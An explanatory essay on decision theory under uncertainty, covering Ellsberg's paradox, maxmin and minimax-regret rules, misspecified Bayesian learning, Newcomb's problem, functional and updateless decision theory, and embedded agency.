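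Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Savage's axioms imply a limit once they cover acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, so his followers are committed to timidity. Suppose the limit is 100, death has a utility of 0, and the woman's present prospects have a utility of 99.9. She would then refuse a 0.2% risk of death for any prize, since the gamble's expected utility would be at most 0.998 × 100 = 99.8. Beckstead and Thomas think timid views tend to require implausibly extreme caution.

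They also object that a timid agent's choices can depend on remote events that she can't affect. If the limit applies to the total happiness in the universe, someone choosing between two rescue plans may need to know how many happy creatures once lived in other galaxies, because this determines how close the total already is to the limit. Timid views don't avoid every long shot, either. If a timid agent is almost sure that the total is close to the limit, her choice makes a real difference only in the unlikely case that it isn't, so she should choose as if that case were true.

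She could instead leave utility unlimited and ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. This violates continuity. If a prize is large enough, any chance of it below her threshold is worth nothing to her and any other chance is worth more than $10, so no chance of it is exactly as good to her as $10. She is also indifferent between two acts that are identical except that one adds a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a life, although that act is never worse and may turn out better. Ignored risks also accumulate, so if she ignores a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster on ten million separate occasions, the probability of at least one disaster is about 63%.

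Continuity also fails if an outcome has infinite value, as salvation does in Pascal's wager. Any chance of salvation, however small, is then worth more than any finite good, so the agent must sacrifice everything else for it. A 50% chance of salvation and a one-in-a-billion chance both have infinite expected utility, so expected utility theory gives her no reason to prefer the first.

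## What should an agent do when it has no basis for a prior?

Allais's lotteries have known odds. Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described a choice in which some of the odds are unknown. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each of four bets pays $90 on certain colours:

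| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $90 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $90 | $0 | $0 to $60 |
| Red or yellow | $90 | $0 | $90 | $30 to $90 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $90 | $90 | $60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet with known odds. No single prior fits both choices, because the first requires a credence in black below 1/3 and the second requires one above 1/3. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow.

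*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argued that many reasonable people have no wish to obey Savage's axioms in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that produces these choices, called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set of priors instead of one. She calculates each act's expected utility under every prior and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. If her set includes every possible mix of black and yellow balls and her utility equals dollars, the lowest figures for the four bets are $30, $0, $30 and $60, so she makes both of the popular choices. If she has a narrower set because she is sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, the figures are $30, $20, $50 and $60, and she chooses the same bets.

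Another economist, Truman Bewley, proposed a stricter rule for the same sets of priors. An agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior in the set, so she has no preference between red and black. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) combines the two rules. Bewley's rule covers the choices she could convince other people are right. Maxmin covers the rest, where she still has to choose and can hope only that nobody could convince her she is wrong.

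### A prior with nothing behind it

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a public health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies an extra vaccine. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. Savage's axioms imply that she should act on a prior, but they allow her to make one up. They argue that it would be irrational to risk babies' lives on a made-up prior.

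An agent with no basis for a prior might give every possibility equal credence to stay neutral, but her credences would then depend on how she lists the possibilities. Suppose she sees a poster for a talk on "cydophines and abordites" and has never heard of either. She might consider only whether the claim that all cydophines are abordites is true or false, and give it a credence of 1/2. But she could also list four possibilities: that cydophines are a kind of abordite, that abordites are a kind of cydophine, that nothing is both, or that the two are unrelated. Her credence that all cydophines are abordites would then be 1/4.

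A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa and colleagues compare a coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses with a stranger's coin that the agent knows nothing about. Her credence in heads is 1/2 for both coins, but only her credence for the first is based on evidence. A Bayesian can reply that the difference appears when the agent learns more. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, ten heads in a row would raise her credence in another head to about 92% for the stranger's coin, but only to about 50.5% for the familiar one. This is a good answer if she has a reason to treat every bias as equally likely, but otherwise she has only replaced one arbitrary prior with another.

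Describing the states in more detail makes a prior harder to justify. If the states cover everything relevant, including all the evidence the agent has ever received, her prior has to be the opinion she held before she received any of it, so she has no evidence to base it on.

Gilboa and colleagues consider two alternatives for the official. She could keep to current practice unless she has a good reason to change it, or she could choose the act with the best worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since the first favours the status quo and the second violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that rationality requires both coherence and justification, and that an agent sometimes can't have both. They compare this to a moral dilemma in which someone wants to give money to a beggar but thinks all equally poor people deserve the same help.

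The argument is convincing against the claim that any coherent prior is good enough, but it does not show that caution is better justified. An official who rejects the vaccine out of caution makes the same choice as one who believes that it kills more babies than it saves. She may have no evidence for that belief either, though she can at least avoid claiming to know it.

### Worlds too large to survey

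The official faces another difficulty if she tries to justify a prior by Savage's axioms. The vaccine may affect whether a baby lives, so a state has to specify what would happen under each act:

| | Lives either way | Lives only with vaccine | Lives only without vaccine | Dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | Lives | Lives | Dies | Dies |
| Don't vaccinate | Lives | Dies | Lives | Dies |

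Two acts and two outcomes give four states. Savage's theorem requires her to rank all 2⁴ = 16 ways of assigning outcomes to those states, but she can perform only two of them. The rest are imaginary acts, such as one under which the baby lives exactly when the vaccine would have made no difference. Only one of the 120 pairs she must compare is a real choice. With three acts and three outcomes, there would be 27 states and about 7.6 trillion conceivable acts.

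She also can't find out which state was the true one, because she sees what happens to a baby under only one of the acts. Gilboa and colleagues contrast this with Ellsberg's urn, where anyone can imagine the three states and eight possible bets, and she can check the colour of the ball. They find the axioms much more compelling for the urn. The official can still calculate expected utilities from just two probabilities, the baby's chance of survival with the vaccine and without it, but the axioms no longer give her a convincing argument for having those probabilities.

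Savage thought that his theory applied only in a small world, where the agent can follow the proverb "look before you leap" and consider every possibility before she acts. He contrasted this proverb with "cross that bridge when you come to it". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory beyond a small world.

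Binmore explains the restriction by describing how he thinks Savage expected people to arrive at a prior. The agent asks herself what she would believe after each thing she might learn, then adjusts her answers until they are consistent. Suppose her credence in rain would be 0.8 after a forecast of rain and 0.3 after a forecast of dry weather, but is 0.2 now. These credences are inconsistent, because her present one should lie between the other two. She might decide that she is underestimating the chance of rain, or that she trusts dry forecasts too little. The prior is the result of these adjustments, and Bayes' rule then merely lets her recover each answer without having to remember it.

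In a large world, an agent can't go through all the possibilities. Binmore's example is the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which involved events many people had never considered. After such a surprise, she may be sensible to rethink her beliefs instead of conditionalizing on the new evidence. He compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to flat-earthers, who use Euclid's geometry on a scale where the Earth's curvature matters. But he has no objection to Bayesian statistics when similar priors have worked well on similar problems.

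A Bayesian can answer that even a rough model helps make a person's hunches coherent, and Gilboa (2014) accepts this in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*. For example, the health official might approve the vaccine because she assumes the virus is common, then refuse to pay for extra hospital beds because she assumes it is rare. Writing down even a crude probability would reveal the conflict. She could also try several priors and see whether her decision changes. These are good reasons to build a model, but if plausible priors lead to different decisions, building a model doesn't settle which prior she should use.

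### A prior that excludes the truth

Bayesians often say that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. According to Binmore, the theorems that support this assume finitely many possible states and a prior that gives each one a positive probability. The graduate student who gave zero probability to being ordinary could therefore never learn from his failed exams that he was.

An agent can make the same mistake by leaving the true hypothesis off her list. Suppose she thinks a coin has either a 40% or a 70% chance of landing heads, and gives each a credence of 1/2, but the coin is fair. If it lands heads in 50 of the first 100 tosses, her odds in favour of 40% will be about 800 to 1. She would then be almost certain of something false, and more tosses would generally make her more certain.

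The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, credences concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis H predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution does:

D(truth, H) = Σ P_true(x) × log(P_true(x) / P_H(x))

Here x ranges over the possible observations. Using natural logarithms, the distance from a fair coin is about 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% one. But relying on the closest hypothesis can still lead to bad decisions. Once she is nearly certain of the 40% hypothesis, she will pay almost $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and lose an average of almost $0.10 per ticket.

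If her hypotheses were 25% and 75% instead, both would be equally far from the truth. Every head would triple the odds in favour of 75%, and every tail would divide them by three. Five more heads than tails would make the odds 243 to 1. Since the lead keeps switching between heads and tails in a long series of fair tosses, she would swing between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails.

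Bayesian learning can fail even when one of the hypotheses it considers is good. In 2017 the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen applied it to 100 simulated data points. About half lay exactly at (0, 0), and the others were scattered randomly around a flat line at zero. The Bayesian model considered polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, including the flat line, which was the best possible prediction. But it wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large at every point, so it produced a wavy curve that predicted new points badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the noiseless points, the same method worked well.

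This happens because a mixture of bad curves can imitate the true pattern of noise, which no single curve in the model can do. Curves that all pass close to (0, 0) spread apart elsewhere, so averaging their predictions gives a narrower distribution where there is no noise and a wider one where there is some. The mixture therefore fits the data well, and Bayes' rule gives the curves in it high credence, although each of them is worse than the flat line. To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise each likelihood to a power below 1, chosen using the data, so that each observation changes the credences less. With a power of 0.5, for example, two observations count as much as one normally would.

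Infra-Bayesianism is a more radical response. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment, have developed it since 2020 for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For example, it can be the set of all distributions in which every even-numbered digit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered digits. The agent can then learn the pattern in the even digits without a model of the odd ones. Similarly, a hypothesis that the data points average zero, with any amount of noise up to some limit, would have included the truth in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment.

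The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across a set of possibilities. If one of its sets contains the truth, and the agent can recover from early mistakes, then in the long run it can do about as well as if it had known from the start that this set was correct. Having a set that contains the truth is a weaker requirement than having the exact truth as a hypothesis. But the agent still has to choose the sets, and it still needs a prior over them.

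### What caution costs

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, so is some behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as paying to avoid information. Suppose an agent who uses maxmin must choose between betting on red or yellow and betting on black or yellow. Before she does, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she is choosing between red and black. Red now has a worst-case value of $30, since there may be 60 black balls, and black has a worst-case value of $0, since there may be none. She would therefore choose red.

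If she heard the answer, she would thus bet on red or yellow, which she values at $30 beforehand. Without hearing it, she would bet on black or yellow, which she values at $60, so she would pay almost $30 not to be told.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because, when it learns that the ball isn't yellow, its update still takes into account what it would have won on yellow. Any mix of balls that makes black less likely makes yellow more likely, so the plan of betting on black or yellow still has a worst-case value of $60, and the agent sticks to it. The drawback is that two agents with the same evidence and the same choice between red and black may choose differently because of what a yellow ball would have paid them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to this sort of dependence, and compare it to caring about sunk costs.

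Learning can also make an agent's credences vaguer, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose she tosses her own coin, the one that landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and the stranger tosses his. A friend who sees both coins tells her only whether they match. If the stranger's coin has a chance p of landing heads, her credence in heads on her own coin should become p if they match and 1 − p if they don't. She has no idea what p is, so whichever answer she hears, her credence spreads from 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, endpoints included. With maxmin, a ticket that pays $1 if her coin landed heads is worth $0.50 to her before the friend speaks and nothing afterwards, so a dealer could sell it to her for $0.50 and then buy it back for a cent.

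Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the friend's answer is relevant. If the stranger's coin nearly always lands heads, a match is strong evidence that hers did too. She has evidence but doesn't know whether it favors heads or tails, and a vaguer credence reflects this. The reply makes sense of her belief, but selling a ticket on a fair coin for a cent is harder to defend.

A very wide set of priors can also stop her from learning at all. Suppose she includes every prior about the stranger's coin that doesn't rule out any bias. After 1,000 heads in a row, some of these priors still make tails almost certain on the next toss. To learn, she has to exclude the priors that respond least to evidence, which requires the kind of judgement she was using the set to avoid.

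Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices come from misapplying a sensible habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. Binmore cites some evidence for this explanation. He and two colleagues found very little preference for known odds when they made it hard to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. Another study found that asking people whether they trusted the experimenter strengthened the preference. These findings weaken Ellsberg's case that people reject the sure-thing principle on reflection, although Gilboa and colleagues report that many people keep their choices after hearing the principle explained. The official's difficulty would remain even if nobody made Ellsberg's choices, because it comes from her lack of evidence.

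### Minimising regret

The economist Charles Manski studies decisions in which the data rule out some possibilities but leave more than one open. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he criticises researchers for "incredible certitude", his term for reporting exact predictions that rest on assumptions they can't support.

Suppose doctors know from long experience that 55% of patients recover with a standard treatment. In a large trial of a new treatment, 20% of the patients dropped out, and 60% of the rest recovered. If none of the dropouts recovered, the overall rate was 0.8 × 60% = 48%. If all of them did, it was 68%. The trial therefore doesn't show which treatment is better, and a larger one with the same dropout rate would leave the same gap. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) derives such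 ranges for missing data, and notes that researchers commonly assume instead that the missing people resemble the others. The range has a clear justification, unlike a set of priors chosen by feel.

Maximin, which considers only an act's worst outcome, favours the standard treatment, since 55% is better than 48%. Savage objected in 1951 that this was too pessimistic and suggested minimising the maximum regret. The regret of an act in a state is the difference between its result and the best result that any available act would have given in that state. The table gives the recovery rates at each end of the range, in per cent, and the maximum regret in percentage points:

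| Plan | New treatment cures 48% | New treatment cures 68% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for everyone | 55 | 55 | 13 |
| New for everyone | 48 | 68 | 7 |
| New for 65%, standard for 35% | 50.45 | 63.45 | 4.55 |

If every patient must have the same treatment, the minimax-regret choice is the new one. If the doctors can divide the patients, the choice is to give the new treatment to 13/(13 + 7) = 65% of them, which makes the regret equal at both ends of the range. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options, minimax regret always leads to such a mixture when the agent doesn't know which is better.

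Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin partly because of how they use evidence. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he points out that maximin ignores the results of a randomised trial. Random variation could make a bad new treatment look good, so any rule that might adopt the new treatment does worse than the standard treatment in some state. Maximin therefore never adopts the new treatment. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), if both treatments could be arbitrarily bad, maximin typically gives no guidance, because every rule has the same worst case.

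Minimax regret doesn't support Ellsberg's choices. An agent could miss out on as much as $30 by betting on red if all 60 of the other balls are black, or by betting on black if none are. Both bets in the other pair also have a maximum regret of $30. So a person can take her ignorance seriously without preferring known odds.

But adding a third option can reverse the rule's choice between the other two. Suppose doctors discover a third treatment that suits the opposite kind of patient. It would cure 75% if the new treatment cures only 48%, and 40% if the new treatment cures 68%. If everyone must have the same treatment, the maximum regret is now 20 points for the standard treatment, 27 for the new one and 28 for the third. Under the rule, the doctors should switch from the new treatment to the standard one, although they have learned nothing about either. Manski replies that obeying an axiom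 against such reversals is not a virtue in itself. His reply is reasonable if the aim is to limit how far the decision can fall short of the best available option, since the third treatment can change which option that is. It will not persuade someone who thinks that a choice between two treatments should depend only on how well those two work.

The rule can also be hard to apply. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that some problems have many minimax-regret solutions and notes that finding a minimax solution can be computationally intractable.

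A Bayesian doctor would give all the patients the same treatment. She would choose the new one if she expected more than 35% of the dropouts to have recovered, because 48% + 0.35 × 20% = 55%. She doesn't need a precise prior for this, only a view about whether the figure is likely to be above 35%. If most of the dropouts left because they moved house, they probably recovered at about the same rate as everyone else, and she can be confident in the new treatment. If she has no idea why they left, dividing the patients between the two treatments limits the possible loss to 4.55 percentage points.

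## What if the choice is itself evidence, or has been predicted?

The doctors' decision about how to divide their patients doesn't change how many of the trial's dropouts recovered, and it isn't evidence about that number. Savage's framework assumes that states are independent of acts in this way. The agent has one probability for each state and uses it to evaluate every act. The forum post *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* points out that she doesn't assign probabilities to her own acts.

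An agent who ignores this condition can talk herself into a foolish choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He lists passing and failing as the states, and his utilities are:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

He should study, even though not studying has the higher utility in both columns and so seems to dominate. He thinks he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 20% chance if he doesn't, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

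This is Jeffrey's method. Under Savage's, the student would replace passing and failing with states that studying can't influence, such as "would pass only if he studied". Both methods give the same answer here, because studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it helps him pass. They can disagree when an act is evidence about a state but doesn't influence it.

### Newcomb's problem

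The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor examined her and guessed what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He has guessed correctly for 99% of the people who took one box and for 99% of those who took both.

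| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's method, weights each state by its probability given the act:

V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × U(act, state)

If utility equals dollars, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so she should take one box.

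Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, each state K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does:

U(act) = Σ P(K) × U(act, K)

Here the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. If her credence that it is full is p, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she should take both whatever p is.

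People who take one box almost always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both almost always leave with a thousand. Since the woman wants only money, it seems perverse for her to choose the act she expects to leave her with less of it.

A defender of taking both boxes can ask the woman to imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise her to take both and get the extra $1,000. So the woman already knows what someone with all the facts would tell her to do. On this view, the people who took one box are rich because the predictor made them a better offer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy but didn't get rich by flying business class.

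According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists respond that the problem rewards irrationality. They can still advise the woman to become the sort of person who takes one box, provided she does so before the predictor examines her. But they think taking only one box is a mistake once he has filled them. This position is consistent, but it implies that she can have good reason to make herself irrational.

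The two theories conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because the evidential formula favours taking one box whenever his accuracy is above 50.05%. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, has written that no real person will ever face Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that researchers could stage it with present technology by using statistical patterns in how people choose. He thinks participants clearly should take both boxes.

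The two formulas can also conflict without a predictor. Suppose two prisoners think alike, and each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. By the evidential formula, each should stay silent, because the expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for silence and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for confession. By the causal formula, each should confess, because that shortens their own sentence whatever the other does.

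### Good news and good results

Causal theorists object that the evidential formula ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, when an agent wants to know which act would do the most good. Suppose a woman believes, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer subtracts 10. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and abstaining is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2, so she should abstain. Yet she is certain that abstaining won't protect her, so she would be giving up a pleasure only to avoid evidence that she has the gene.

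The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with the tickle defence. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, the woman can notice whether she has the desire before she decides. Suppose she does have it, and her credence in cancer rises to 0.8. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the gene. Smoking is still worth −7, but abstaining is now worth −8, so she should smoke.

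Eells thought that the same reasoning would lead an evidential theorist to take both of Newcomb's boxes, because she can examine the same beliefs and desires that the predictor examined. This works only if she knows her own mind well enough. If the predictor understands how she makes decisions better than she does, her choice could still be evidence of the prediction. The tickle defence therefore makes the two theories agree in many ordinary cases, but not necessarily in all.

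Evidential theorists also have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor offers to open the opaque box before the woman chooses. Whatever she saw, she would take both boxes, and he would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. By her formula, looking is worth $11,000 and not looking is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the decision to look is not itself evidence about what she will find.

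### Choosing what a procedure concludes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory on which the woman should take one box and the smoker should smoke. They argue that the two cases differ even by causal standards. Before the predictor examines her, a causal theorist would sign a contract to take one box, since signing would make the million more likely, but she would refuse to sign one never to smoke, since that wouldn't remove the gene.

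They explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are adding 6,288 and 1,048, both display 7,336, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor who models the woman's reasoning reasons much as she does. Functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure that may operate in more than one place. She asks what would happen if this procedure concluded "one box" and if it concluded "both". In each case she supposes there is a 99% chance that the predictor's model reached the same conclusion. The values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. The gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the smoker uses the same credence in cancer for smoking and for abstaining, and she smokes.

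The theory also differs from both rivals when the agent already knows what the other party did. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing, so an evidential or causal theorist wouldn't pay. If he can predict this about himself, he can't honestly promise to pay, and she will probably leave him behind. A functional theorist pays, because the driver's decision depended on a prediction of what his decision procedure would conclude. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, someone who will pay has an expected loss of about $11,000, compared with $990,000 for someone who promises falsely.

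The main criticism is that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output. A procedure is a mathematical function, so if it gives "one box" for a certain input, it cannot give "both" for that input, just as 6,288 and 1,048 cannot add up to 7,337. The woman therefore has to reason about what would be true if something logically impossible happened. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Scientists can work out causes from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for these logical connections. The formal version of functional decision theory assumes that the agent already has a correct map of them.

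Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. Such reasoning can be useful, but the woman needs to know which facts about the predictor would change along with her conclusion. Suppose he is right 60% of the time because he has noticed that people with good exam grades usually take both boxes. His guess then seems more like the gene than like a second calculator, and she should take both. If he combines her grades with a rough model of her reasoning, she has to decide how much of his accuracy comes from each. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a less accurate model weakens the connection, but they give no general way to measure its strength.

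Neal tries to explain why taking one box is appealing without abandoning causal decision theory. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the woman's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and she couldn't tell whether she was the real woman or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real woman, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box therefore has a causal advantage of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, provided that the simulated woman wants the real one to have the money. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the driver in the desert if the driver detects lies without simulating anyone.

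In all three theories, an agent should evaluate an act by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability if she performs the act, and adding the results. The theories differ in what "if" means. Evidential theorists suppose that the agent learns of the act, causal theorists suppose that she brings it about, and functional theorists suppose that her decision procedure outputs it. In 1999 Joyce proved a representation theorem general enough to cover the evidential and causal theories, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it also covers their functional theory.

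Newcomb's problem therefore shows that the instruction to maximise expected utility is incomplete, without being a counterexample to it. Two people could agree about every probability and utility in the problem and still disagree about how many boxes to take. Savage's axioms can't settle their disagreement, because the axioms apply only after someone has decided what counts as independent of the act.

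### The best plan and the best act

In a stranger case, the plan that was best in advance differs from the act that is best now. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a perfectly honest and reliable predictor tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She hadn't heard of the arrangement until now and will never meet the predictor again.

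| Plan | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. Her credence in heads is now 0, so paying only costs her $100. If she conditionalizes and then maximises expected utility, she refuses, whether she uses the evidential or the causal formula.

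In ordinary decisions, planning ahead and waiting for the evidence lead to the same act. The doctor's plan to treat after a positive test affects only patients who test positive, so she can find the best plan by working out the best act for each result separately. The woman can't divide her problem up this way, because what she would do on tails determines what she gets on heads.

The computer scientist Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 for problems like this. An updateless agent uses her prior to choose a plan for everything she might observe. She then follows the plan without asking whether it is still best by her posterior. Here, she pays the $100. She can still be certain that the coin landed tails, and the accuracy arguments for conditionalization still apply to her beliefs. But her updated beliefs no longer determine which act she values most.

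*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a less fantastic example. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability, p, that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and the rules give Bob a reason to report his true credence. If her card is low and she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high one. Always showing low cards therefore costs her $0.50 on average, while never showing any card costs $0.25, because Bob's credence stays at 1/2. An updateless agent hides her low card, although showing it would be better for her in this round, the only one she will play.

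The resolute saver did something similar when she kept to her plan even though the dealer offered her something she preferred. But she had made a plan, while the woman in Nesov's problem had no chance to make one. If someone had offered the woman a binding contract before the toss, a causal theorist would have told her to sign it. An updateless agent must act as if she had signed it, and a critic can reasonably ask why she should honour an agreement she never made.

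A commenter on Nesov's post raised another difficulty by imagining a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. If p is the probability of meeting the rival instead of the original, the plan to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the plan to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better plan only if p is below about 33%. Once the original predictor appears, an ordinary Bayesian would ignore the rival, but an updateless agent still has to consider how likely the rival seemed beforehand, and she may have had no basis for estimating that.

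Another commenter described a version with higher stakes. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have explained how to build advanced AI safely. It landed tails, so the predictor asks the agent to murder 15 people. An updateless agent who had thought the knowledge valuable enough would have to kill them, even though she knows that nobody will benefit.

Updateless decision theory relies unusually heavily on the prior. For an ordinary Bayesian, evidence can gradually correct a poor prior. An updateless agent uses her prior to choose a plan for responding to evidence, and later evidence can't change how she evaluates that plan. If she uses the opinions she held before she had any evidence, she is relying on the part of Bayesian theory that is hardest to justify, but if she goes back only as far as this morning, she needs a reason for stopping there. Updateless choice keeps probabilities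 and utilities but doesn't evaluate acts by the agent's current beliefs, so it departs further from standard Bayesian decision theory than either side of the dispute over Newcomb's problem does.

### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant add that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Like Savage's small world, this assumption is unrealistic for an agent that keeps thinking of new possibilities. They consider this difficulty part of a wider problem, which they call embedded agency.

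"Embedded Agency" contrasts a person playing a video game with a robot that lives in the environment it is trying to change. The player is outside the game and can work out what each button would do without thinking about his own brain. The robot is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. Any accurate model would also have to include the robot itself, because the robot and its choices are part of the world.

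Suppose the robot can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, its credence that it will take the $5 is 0. To evaluate taking the $5, the evidential formula then requires the probability of an outcome given an act with probability 0, which is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

A robot that reasons by logical proof can even end up with the $5. Suppose its program searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If the robot could prove the claim "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the claim would then be true, and so would the second half, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of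 the claim would make the claim true. Löb's theorem states that when a system can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the claim. Given enough time, the robot finds the proof and takes the $5.

One remedy is for the robot to act at random occasionally, so that it learns what each act leads to. This helps with banknotes but can mislead it in other cases. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard might face an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, which could pay well, but wouldn't hire an applicant who routinely steals. So the results of doing something occasionally at random are a poor guide to the results of doing it reliably.

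People don't have this trouble with the two notes, because they think about the money and ignore what their choice would imply about themselves. Causal decision theory formalises something similar. It avoids dividing by zero because it never conditions on the act, but the robot still has to know what its act influences. If an identical robot in another room has the same program and experiences, the two will do the same thing whether each regards itself as choosing for both or only for itself. But the probabilities each should use depend on which view it takes.

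## How does the theory apply to agents with limited time and memory?

A robot that is part of its world can't hold a complete model of that world, and even a model of a few dozen facts can exceed its memory. Suppose a medical robot tracks whether a patient has a certain disease and whether she has each of 29 symptoms. These 30 yes/no facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, so the robot would need about a billion numbers to store a credence in every combination. With 50 facts, it would need about a quadrillion. Storing one credence per fact isn't enough, because the robot's credences in fever and in coughing don't determine its credence that the patient has both.

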